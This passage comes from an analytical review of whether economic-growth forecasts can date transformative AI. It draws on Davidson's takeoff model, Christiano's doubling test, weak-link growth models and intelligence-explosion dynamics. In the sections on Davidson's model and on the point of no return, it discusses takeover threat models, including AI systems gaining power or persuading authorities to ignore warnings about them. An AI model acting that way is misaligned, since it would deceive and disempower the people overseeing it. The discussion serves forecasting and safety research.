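If the loop did drive past growth, Davidson's objection also helps explain why the model gives 7% growth for 2020. Davidson considers the unadjusted model more informative about how fast the economy could grow if the population were as large as the economy could support. On that reading, the loop was not running in 2020, and growth would have reached 30% in 2043 if it had been.

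If AI restarts the loop, a forecast of when the loop restarts is also a forecast of when that AI arrives. But the model can't forecast this date, because it assumes the loop never stopped.

Suppose output grows by 3% a year from 2020 until AI restarts the loop in 2035. The simplified formula for the original curve implies that growth would then jump to 9% and reach 30% in about 2049. If AI restarted the loop in 2060 instead, growth would jump to 14% and reach 30% in about 2067. The curve gives a date for 30% growth once an AI date is assumed, but it gives no reason to prefer 2035 to 2060.

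Even the delays of 14 and seven years are rough. Growth would not rise immediately, because firms would first have to build the AI systems. A loop that runs on AI may also behave differently from one that ran on people. Davidson points out that AI systems can be copied, that they may need more or fewer resources than a person, that making them smarter may be easy or hard, and that people may not want to hand tasks over to them.

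The growth record is therefore fairly weak evidence about the economic impact of AI, and it provides very little evidence about when AI will arrive. Growth does affect the arrival date, since a richer world can spend more on chips and research, but the effect is modest. After 20 years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year is only about a third larger than one growing at 2%.

Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel consumption from global temperatures. Fuel use raises temperatures, but with a delay and alongside other influences, so it is better to forecast fuel use by studying the demand for fuel. GDP is, if anything, a worse guide to AI than temperature is to fuel use, because temperature records already include warming from fossil fuels, whereas output up to 2019 reflects almost nothing of what advanced AI might do.

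### What the growth record is still good for

In *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, Kokotajlo finds the model useful only for answering people who call TAI unprecedented. Davidson gives the same answer to the objection that 30% growth is far outside anything on record. Growth has already risen tenfold twice, and anyone who ruled out either increase beforehand on the same grounds would have been wrong. Two increases in about seven thousand years show that another is possible, but they are little evidence that it is close.

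Economists who forecast growth to 2100 have mostly left out such increases. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% a year. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and had no question about explosive growth, and they rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average.

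Karnofsky uses the growth record to decide how strong the evidence for TAI needs to be. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021), he considers AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which might raise growth to 100% a year or more. He answers the objection that the world doesn't change that fast by pointing out that growth sped up for most of history, so the steady growth of the past two centuries could be a "blip". He says this bears on the burden of proof and is not his main forecast, and he admits that steady growth makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of TAI by 2036.

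This is a sound reply to someone who argues that TAI would cause explosive growth, that explosive growth is absurd, and that TAI is therefore not coming this century. But it doesn't help predict when TAI will arrive. On Karnofsky's account, the blip ends when new technology restores the feedback loop, and he can't work out from the growth record when that will be. He remarks that the model's dates for explosive growth, 2043 to 2065, are not far from his own expectations for AI. That agreement is weak evidence, since it disappears once the model starts from actual growth rates.

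A forecast can address AI directly while using very little information. An earlier report by Davidson, which Karnofsky also cites, uses only how long people have been trying to build AI with human-level abilities, how much effort they have put in, and that they had not succeeded by 2021. Its best guesses are an 8% chance of success by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own figures for the AI he describes are more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds for the same years. He justifies the difference with evidence about AI itself.

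## Whether growth speeds up before or after the most capable AI

Weaker AI might speed up growth years before anyone builds the most capable AI, meaning systems that can do all the cognitive work people do, or that could take control away from people. The lag from the most capable AI to faster growth would then be negative, so anyone using a growth date to estimate when the most capable AI arrives would need to add years rather than subtract them.

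The order depends on two lengths of time. The gap, G, runs from the first AI that could push growth past a chosen threshold to the most capable AI. The delay, D, is how long the weaker AI takes to actually push growth past that threshold. Then

lag = D − G

If the gap is three years, growth passes the threshold two years after the most capable AI exists when the delay is five years, and two years before when the delay is one year. People who disagree about the order therefore disagree about whether the delay is longer than the gap.

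### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects growth to speed up before the most capable AI arrives. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year; at 3% a year, it takes about 23 years. People call the outcome a "slow takeoff" if the prediction holds and a "fast takeoff" if it fails, though even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than any on record.

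The argument is that someone will build a slightly worse AI before the most capable one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that this earlier AI would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast as the most capable AI would bring. Investors have a reason to fund the earlier AI. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it.

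Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the second step. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over whether nearly finished technologies have nearly the same effects as finished ones. Yudkowsky gave two examples where they don't. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it produced little power at that point. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied to the second example that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make each AI system as useful as they can. This is a good reason to expect useful weaker systems, but it doesn't establish how long they will be in use before better ones replace them. If they were replaced after six months, the world economy would have little time to double.

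Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2, as in the toy hyperbolic economy. The ratio is about 1.5 on Roodman's smooth curve. Davidson counts ratios of 4 or more as fast takeoff. He expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and thinks there is more than a 20% chance of one above 8.

Historical data mostly support the lower figures. The four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, and the five or so since then were below 2. The research group AI Impacts looked for exceptions and found a plausible one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming.

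Even steady progress in AI can fail the test. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow smoothly for years while it is too small to notice, and then suddenly dominate. One reply to the post gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output. Together with ordinary growth, that rise had already doubled the economy once, so the example passes the test.

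If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. The economy has by then grown by about a quarter over the previous four years, so this scenario fails the test even though AI progresses just as smoothly.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's takeoff speeds report, published by Open Philanthropy, models the gap as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable, that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough chips to replace the people doing the work. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson thinks that by 100%, it could very likely disempower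 humanity permanently.

The model measures the gap as the extra effective compute needed to train the stronger AI, where effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The time it takes to close the gap depends on how fast developers increase effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that the stronger AI needs 10,000 times as much, but he thinks anything from 10 to 100 million times is plausible. The evidence is thin. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a factor of about 100, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much training, suggests about 100,000.

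The speed depends on how fast algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and spending grows. A simple calculation that ignores help from AI gives about eight years for the factor of 10,000. Adding more realistic limits on investment raises this to 12 years. If AI can automate part of the research and raise the output that pays for chips, the estimate falls to five years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. The median was about three years, with an 80% range from 10 months to 12.5 years.

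The simulations also give the path of world output, which shows which comes first.

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of world output | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

Growth passes 10% four to five years before full automation and 30% a little over two years before. Both lags are negative, as Christiano expects. But interpolating between the medians gives growth of a little over 80% in the four years before the economy's first one-year doubling, just short of the doubling his test requires.

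But the model assumes that AI is deployed without delay, so growth has to speed up first, and Davidson says this makes its growth rates too high. A delay of two and a half years would be enough to put 30% growth after full automation, unless the delay also slowed AI research. Davidson doubts that it would slow research much, because AI research and chip production face fewer regulations than products sold to the public. He expects the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than in the model, and "plausibly negative".

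The gap also shrinks if advanced AI is easier to build. Under Davidson's main assumptions, the median year in which AI could do all cognitive tasks is 2043. When he cut the median training requirement by a factor of about 100,000, that year moved to 2033 and the gap shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. So if the most capable AI arrives early, weaker systems have less time to raise growth before it does.

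### The point of no return

The point of no return that concerns Kokotajlo could come before the most capable AI exists. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

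He gives several reasons why they might differ. The skills needed to win a political or military contest may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy. An AI that replaces workers has to be cheaper than they are, but one that advises a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. And a contest for power can end in less time than it takes to build factories.

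In some of his scenarios, AI systems gain power themselves or persuade the authorities to ignore warnings about them. In others, people misuse weaker AI, rival powers keep their best systems off the market, or AI-driven persuasion damages public debate so badly that the remaining problems become much harder to solve. No single scenario has to be likely, because in any of them the point of no return would come before growth speeds up.

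The list shows that this order is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the order is probable, because a similar list could be made of ways for growth to come first. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could also arrive with the acceleration or years after it, but in a later review of the post he wrote that the point of no return will probably come before the acceleration and that most of the risk from AI lies in such scenarios. Christiano told him he was still unconvinced. He expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appear.

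Kokotajlo also describes two cases in which the doubling test is misleading. In one, weaker AI is profitable and everyone can see the technology advancing, but deployment takes years. The point of no return passes, and growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. The economy fails the test even though AI developed gradually. In the other, a government builds a human-level system that is too expensive to use widely but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. The economy speeds up gradually afterwards and passes the test, although the point of no return came first. Christiano's test therefore measures the shape of the growth curve, and passing it would not prove that the lag was negative.

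### Yudkowsky on regulation

Yudkowsky argues that growth may not speed up until late in AI's development, because much of the economy is limited by permission rather than technology. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting approval to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. Flawless machine translation would not open borders to foreign workers, and AI that could build houses cheaply would still face the rules that stop people from building them now. On this view, world output stays on trend until some AI is powerful enough to get around these barriers.

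Christiano replied that AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block these, but he found it improbable that all would. Yudkowsky answered that developed countries tend to make the same mistakes together, such as restricting immigration. Christiano also argued that deployment would speed up gradually, with AI of intermediate power taking an intermediate time to spread. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve.

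Regulating part of the economy is not enough to keep growth down. If half the economy were closed to AI and grew at 3%, total growth would still reach 30% with the other half growing at 57%. That rate is high, and the closed half could become a weak link, but Yudkowsky's conclusion requires barriers in nearly every large sector of nearly every large country. His examples are mostly housing, medicine and transport, where rules are unusually strict, so they are better evidence for a long delay in those sectors than for no acceleration anywhere.

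It is also easy to mistake slow adoption for evidence about AI itself. In a discussion of Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, one commenter pointed out that obstacles to AI's economic impact are a reason to expect gradual progress without much economic effect, not sudden progress. In terms of the formula, these obstacles lengthen the delay without changing the gap. The short post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* similarly argues that very strong AI tools could exist for some time without making everyone rich, and that rules that keep them out of housing probably wouldn't keep them out of AI safety research.

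### Acceleration inside laboratories

AI companies don't need a regulator's approval to use their own systems for research. If those systems speed up AI research before they are widely sold, the gap shrinks while the delay for the rest of the economy stays the same, which makes the lag more positive. Kokotajlo includes this among his scenarios. Researchers may use the first AI able to raise growth to build several generations of better AI before it has raised growth.

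Davidson's model contains a mild version of this. It assumes AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so AI may be doing 40% of the tasks in research when it could do 20% of the tasks in the wider economy. Davidson also expects less than a year between AI that matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks and AI that far surpasses them, which is too short for most firms to reorganise around the earlier system.

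At first, such an acceleration would hardly affect GDP. In 2021 Christiano put annual spending at roughly $10 billion for AI research and $100 billion for research on computer hardware. Together these were about 0.1% of world output, so even a sudden doubling would have added only a tenth of a percentage point to growth. He expected the spending to reach trillions of dollars before AI became powerful enough to transform everything. At that scale the acceleration would noticeably raise GDP even if AI companies sold nothing, because building chips and data centres counts as production.

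In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between AI capability, deployment and social change. They call AI's contribution to AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners rethink any assumption of slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

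The companies are best placed to measure this, but competition and fear of regulation give them reasons not to share the results. Outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues consider far less reliable. The review doesn't estimate how large the acceleration is or how long it could stay inside the laboratories. Cotra, also writing in 2026, thought adoption within the AI industry trails capability by at most a couple of years. Few people expect hospitals or builders to move that fast, so this view makes the scenario more plausible.

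### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent for power shifting before growth speeds up. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and he reads Roodman's chart as showing that growth only really picked up around 1850. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution at a much higher speed, as Christiano has suggested, the equivalent of the conquests could come before growth visibly speeds up.

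A commenter on the post replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in Europe, and cited population figures as evidence. Population is a reasonable stand-in for output in this period because output still limited population.

| Annual population growth | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

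Although these rates are small, Britain was growing fast by earlier standards before 1500 and faster still by 1700. Growth of 0.14% a year sustained from 5000 BC to 1000 AD would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, while the usual estimates imply something closer to 50 times.

Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should speed up there first, but he kept the parallel. In his data, world output grew more slowly around 1700 (0.40% a year) than around 1350 (0.47%), when the world was recovering from earlier disasters. He argued that an observer could not have been sure a new era had begun until about 1700, and that the point of no return had passed by then. The commenter gave a modern equivalent in which US output doubles in 15 years and then in seven, and only at the end of those seven years is it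 clear that something fundamental has changed. The commenter would not have been surprised by that scenario. Kokotajlo said that after the exchange he thought the parallel was weaker evidence for a disconnect between growth and power than he had believed.

Britain's growth sped up well before it built most of its empire, but Spain conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century while its population was growing hardly faster than in the Middle Ages. Faster growth was therefore not necessary for conquest or a reliable warning of it. Kokotajlo himself advises against relying heavily on the comparison, and one episode can't establish how often power shifts before growth speeds up.

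The point about national output matters for anyone forecasting when world growth will accelerate. Suppose one country produces a quarter of world output and AI raises its growth to 10%, while the rest of the world grows at 3%. World growth would be under 5%. For that country alone to lift world growth to 30%, its output would have to more than double in a year. The acceleration could be obvious in the leading country for years before world growth passes the threshold.

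### Adjusting a growth date

If Christiano is right, someone who knows only that world growth will first reach 30% in 2050 should expect the most capable AI to come later than that. Davidson's medians would put it in about 2052 with no deployment lag, but in about 2047 with a five-year lag. Acceleration inside laboratories would make it earlier still.

Kokotajlo's argument is a reason to date the point of no return earlier than 2050, but it doesn't establish how much earlier, and he leaves open that the right date is later. On Yudkowsky's view, if 30% growth ever happens, it happens because AI has become powerful enough to overcome the barriers, so the growth and the point of no return come at nearly the same time. But the growth may never happen, or nobody may be left to record it, so a forecast of steady growth to 2050 is no evidence that such AI is far away.

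If we have no view on who is right, it makes sense to widen the range in both directions. If the gap and the delay could each last from one to ten years, a growth date of 2050 means the most capable AI could arrive any time from 2041 to 2059.

The growth date helps a little in choosing where in that range to put the most weight. If it is early, AI was probably easy to build and the gap short, which favours subtracting from it. A late date is harder to interpret. It could mean that AI is hard to build, so weaker systems have time to raise growth first and the most capable AI comes even later than the growth date. It could also mean that adoption is slow and the most capable AI arrived long before growth sped up.

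## What growth models say about the delay

Economists use growth models to estimate how output would change as machines take over more of the work. Most of these models imply very fast growth once AI can replace people at everything. They differ on the period before that, when AI does some tasks extremely well and people still do the rest. The lag between capable AI and faster growth depends largely on how long that period lasts and how fast output rises during it.

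*Economic growth under transformative AI*, a literature survey by Trammell and Korinek, describes models in which AI lowers the growth rate, models in which it raises the rate permanently, and models in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

### Why automation could make growth explode

Today, savings can buy more machines but not more people. If a factory doubles its machines and keeps the same staff, its output less than doubles, so each round of investment adds less than the one before. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models AI as capital that replaces labour at more and more tasks. Once capital can do all the tasks, investment can expand the labour supply as well as the stock of machines, and its returns stop falling.

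Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments for and against growth of more than 30% a year. One of their models produces such growth without any new ideas. Its workers can be human or digital, and savings pay for both digital workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

By one estimate, about $15,000 of hardware can do as much computation as a human brain. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, a digital worker would cost about $15,000, and the economy would need to save about 20% of its output, which is normal for Western countries. At $50,000 per digital worker, the required saving rate would be 46%. In this model, halving the cost of a digital worker raises the growth rate by about 60%.

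New ideas strengthen the effect. Growth speeds up if the exponents on the inputs that grow with output add up to more than 1, a condition that Roodman's figures met once AI could replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu use an exponent of about 0.32 for ideas, so the exponent on capital, including digital workers, must be above 0.68. It would be 1 if doubling every machine and every worker doubled output. Scarce land or energy would have to reduce that exponent by almost a third to prevent the acceleration.

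Delays in building digital workers make little difference to this result. When Erdil and Besiroglu tested a version in which investment takes a few years to have its full effect, predicted growth fell only slightly. Such delays would postpone the start of fast growth without preventing it.

All of this assumes that AI can replace people across most or all of the economy. If it can do only part of the work, the tasks left to people may hold back everything else.

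### The weak-link ceiling

How much a weak link matters depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is near 0, production needs tasks in nearly fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. As σ rises towards 1, firms can more easily make do with less of one task by using more of another.

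Suppose that people do every task at first, and that AI then does a share s of the tasks, free and in unlimited amounts. The workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks. If σ is below 1, output per worker can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives this ceiling for AI research, but it applies to any production process with the same structure.

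If AI takes over half the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5⁻², or fourfold. If σ is near 0, the ceiling is twofold, because twice as many people work on each remaining task and nothing else can make up for their limited output. Spread evenly over 15 years, a fourfold rise works out to 9.7% growth a year and a twofold rise to 4.7%. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of tasks.

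| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling, σ near 0 | Annual growth over 15 years | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Annual growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4-fold | 2.4% | 2-fold | 4.9% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4.7% | 4-fold | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 17% | 100-fold | 36% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 36% | 10,000-fold | 85% |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. Growth of 30% a year for 15 years would multiply output by 51. For that to happen, AI would have to take over 86% of tasks if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and 98% if σ is near 0. An AI that did half of all tasks perfectly would therefore fall well short, even if everyone used it.

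The result also depends on the workers AI replaces changing jobs. If they stay idle, the exponent in the formula becomes −σ/(1 − σ). Automating half the tasks then doubles output when σ is 0.5 but adds almost nothing when σ is near 0.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) gives weak links as the main reason to expect a delay. He thinks it is distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but only after it has automated the vast majority of the weak links. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

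Jones's essay appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The journal's managing editor describes one of its illustrative calculations in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). In that calculation, replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19%. The version of the formula in which displaced workers stay idle gives 19% when σ is about 0.2. If those workers moved to other tasks, output could rise almost 2.4-fold. Spread over 15 years, the two gains amount to growth of 1.2% and 5.9% a year, so a forecast of modest growth may depend as much on what happens to displaced workers as on what AI can do.

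### What the ceiling leaves out

The formula's most important omission is capital accumulation. It treats workers as the only input to the tasks that AI doesn't do, but machines already do many of those tasks, and people can build more machines.

Suppose machines do 40% of tasks, people do 60%, and AI takes over half of the people's tasks. With σ at 0.5 and a fixed stock of other machines, output rises 1.8-fold. Those other machines are now scarce, so firms have a reason to build more. If firms kept building them until they were no longer a constraint, output would approach 6.7 times its original level, with AI still doing the same 30% of tasks.

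Capital accumulation therefore raises the eventual gain, but it takes time. Firms have to save or borrow, then build factories, power stations and data centres. The formula leaves out this delay too, because it assumes unlimited AI from the start. It also omits new ideas, improvements in how people do the remaining tasks, and the automation of further tasks.

Models that include more of these forces can produce fast growth well before full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it has automated roughly 50–70%. This is consistent with the weak-link formula, which limits how far output can rise but not how fast. Even without extra capital, output can double when AI takes over 30% of tasks and σ is 0.5, and doubling takes almost four years at 20% annual growth.

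### A slow acceleration

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) compares US data with a weak-link model that includes capital and new ideas. It estimates that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Automation has therefore driven growth for decades without speeding it up.

In their account, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. After ten years at that rate, the machine is about a third more productive than the worker would have been. Output can therefore take years to respond even when every firm adopts a technology as soon as it is profitable.

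In the model's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation follows its past pattern in the private economy. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

These dates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call heroic. In an earlier version, full automation led to infinite income only after about two centuries, according to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk on it. Together, the two results support the claim that weak links can cause a long delay more strongly than they support any particular length for that delay.

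In this model, firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply, so the delay comes from slow progress between machines that can do some tasks and machines that can do nearly all of them, not from reluctant managers. Someone who dates transformative AI (TAI) to the first system that beats experts at most computer work could find a lag of decades. For someone who dates it to when machines can do everything, including physical work, most of that delay comes before TAI and the remaining lag is short.

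Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises the model along these lines. In the fastest scenario the post discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. This disagreement is largely about the capability date. Bayesian Investor also questions the assumption that production needs a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti allow new ways of doing each task, but no task is ever removed. If firms can redesign production to remove a human step, that step stops being a weak link even though no machine has learned to do it.

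*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper projected that output would be only 4% higher by 2040.

### When automated research makes growth explode

AI could also speed up growth by improving itself. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study the conditions under which automating research produces explosive growth. In their model, as Tadepalli describes it, AI is one sector in a network where progress in each sector helps the others.

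The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the central feedback loop. Let A be the efficiency of AI that can do research as well as people can, and C the computing power available to it. The amount of research labour is C × A, so better AI means more researchers. The speed at which A improves is then proportional to

C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent λ measures how much an increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up research by more than it slows it by making new ideas harder to find. Efficiency then grows hyperbolically, even with a fixed amount of computing power.

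Automating research can make growth explode by itself only if the returns to research effort, the ratio λ/β, exceed 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it down, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. For the economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use a ratio of only 0.32. At that ratio, automating research would not make growth explode by itself, although it could together with the accumulation of capital. Software for AI may be an exception, which is one reason to expect AI to improve rapidly before economic output grows much faster.

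Chan and colleagues report that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could trigger an intelligence explosion, even if hard-to-automate research tasks create bottlenecks.

Tadepalli's model shows how this can happen. AI never takes over the last research task, but the share left to people keeps shrinking. With σ at 0.5, cutting that share from 10% to 5% raises the ceiling on research output from 100-fold to 400-fold. Progress keeps accelerating if the ceiling rises fast enough and AI also becomes efficient enough to supply the extra labour. This qualifies Jones and Tonetti's result that growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. AI progress exploded in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which hold computing power and the number of human researchers fixed. AI's efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%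 of them. The model leaves out the computing power that research needs for experiments, so the true probability of an explosion could be lower.

AI progress could also explode without an explosion in output. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that generally surpasses people might not speed up technological progress much, in which case a fast research loop would only lengthen the lag.

Ord adds that, mathematically, growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, however large the improvements are. If an economy needed at least two years to design and build each generation of equipment, its output could not become infinite. But if each generation raised output by 70%, output would still grow by about 30% a year, so the economy would have a growth date but no explosion date.

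### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, based on assumptions about AI. It does not assign them probabilities. In each scenario, GDP depends mainly on how many tasks AI could do, how often people use it for them, and how much it raises productivity when they do.

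| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%, so the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point. All three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026, when AI affects 14% of tasks and people use it about a tenth of the time on those tasks. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

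The model multiplies AI's capability by how often people use it, and only the result affects productivity. A small productivity gain alone therefore doesn't show whether AI is weak or companies are slow to deploy it. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it only as often as in the modest one, it would do 10% of tasks, less than in the substantial scenario. By the paper's first-order formula, total factor productivity would be about 5% higher than without AI, compared with about 14% in the extreme scenario.

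The public's expectations show a similar gap. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults. The median answers imply that AI will affect 44% of tasks by 2030, close to the extreme scenario, but that people will use it only 40% of the time, as in the substantial scenario. The model produces roughly the substantial scenario's GDP when these and the other median answers are used as inputs.

The extreme scenario still assumes far less than full automation. AI affects only cognitive work, robots do not improve rapidly, and new research does not lead to further automation. The extra ideas that AI helps produce add very little by 2030, so growth of 15% comes almost entirely from AI doing existing work more cheaply. The paper's model cannot produce the accelerating growth that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study. Without better robots, the model's main source of growth would run out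 once AI did all the cognitive work.

In another respect the scenario may be too fast. Its capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, investment would have to average around 70% of GDP from mid-2026 to 2030, compared with about 24% without AI. Much of the money would have to come from abroad. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond more strongly than historical saving rates imply. They argue that firms can finance computing equipment on world markets and build it within a year or two. If capital responded more slowly, growth would take longer to reach 15%, even with the same AI and the same willingness to use it.

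### What double-digit growth would require

Some people in the AI industry expect growth of this kind soon. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a notice of an essay by the economists Moll and Imas, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10–15% a year and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. Moll and Imas conclude that double-digit growth in advanced economies is extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. Several things would have to happen together for them to be wrong, and there is a serious case for each.

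AI would have to take over most of the work, or the tasks left to people would have to matter less than weak-link models assume. The best argument for this is that AI is far more general than earlier machines, so one system may learn thousands of tasks at once. The value of σ is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the ceiling disappears if σ is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu consider another weak link, people's preference for goods and services that other people produce, but they think those who raise this objection often don't take seriously the idea of an AI that can replace people flexibly. Still, nobody has yet shown that AI can do nearly all physical work, and the last 10% or so of tasks are unusually important in the weak-link calculation.

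Firms would also have to adopt the technology quickly. In the extreme scenario, people go from using AI for about 10% of the work it can affect in mid-2026 to 60% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues point out that people have adopted the best language models faster than this, although most earlier technologies spread much more slowly. Using a chatbot for some tasks is easier than reorganising a company around AI, so the speed of early adoption is weak evidence of how quickly the rest will happen.

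The economy would then have to build capital at an exceptional rate. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have grown by more than 10% many times. Some East Asian economies have also saved far more than the 20% of output that Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation requires. These cases show that an economy can invest and reorganise very quickly, at least when it is copying existing technology. High returns could attract more savings, but in the extreme scenario the net return to capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% while the amount of capital grows enormously.

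Finally, neither regulation nor scarce resources could hold growth back for long. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that governments would need lasting global coordination to block such valuable technology, especially as the cost of training AI falls. They also find that people who expect land, energy or physical limits to stop the acceleration rarely calculate how soon that would happen. But the lack of a calculation doesn't show that the limits are distant, and Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation, land and energy among the reasons for doubt.

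Fast growth requires all four of these things at once, so it is less likely than any one of the arguments suggests. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be only 24%. But success in one makes success in the others more likely, because AI that could do most work would also make investment more profitable, help firms reorganise, and design the power plants.

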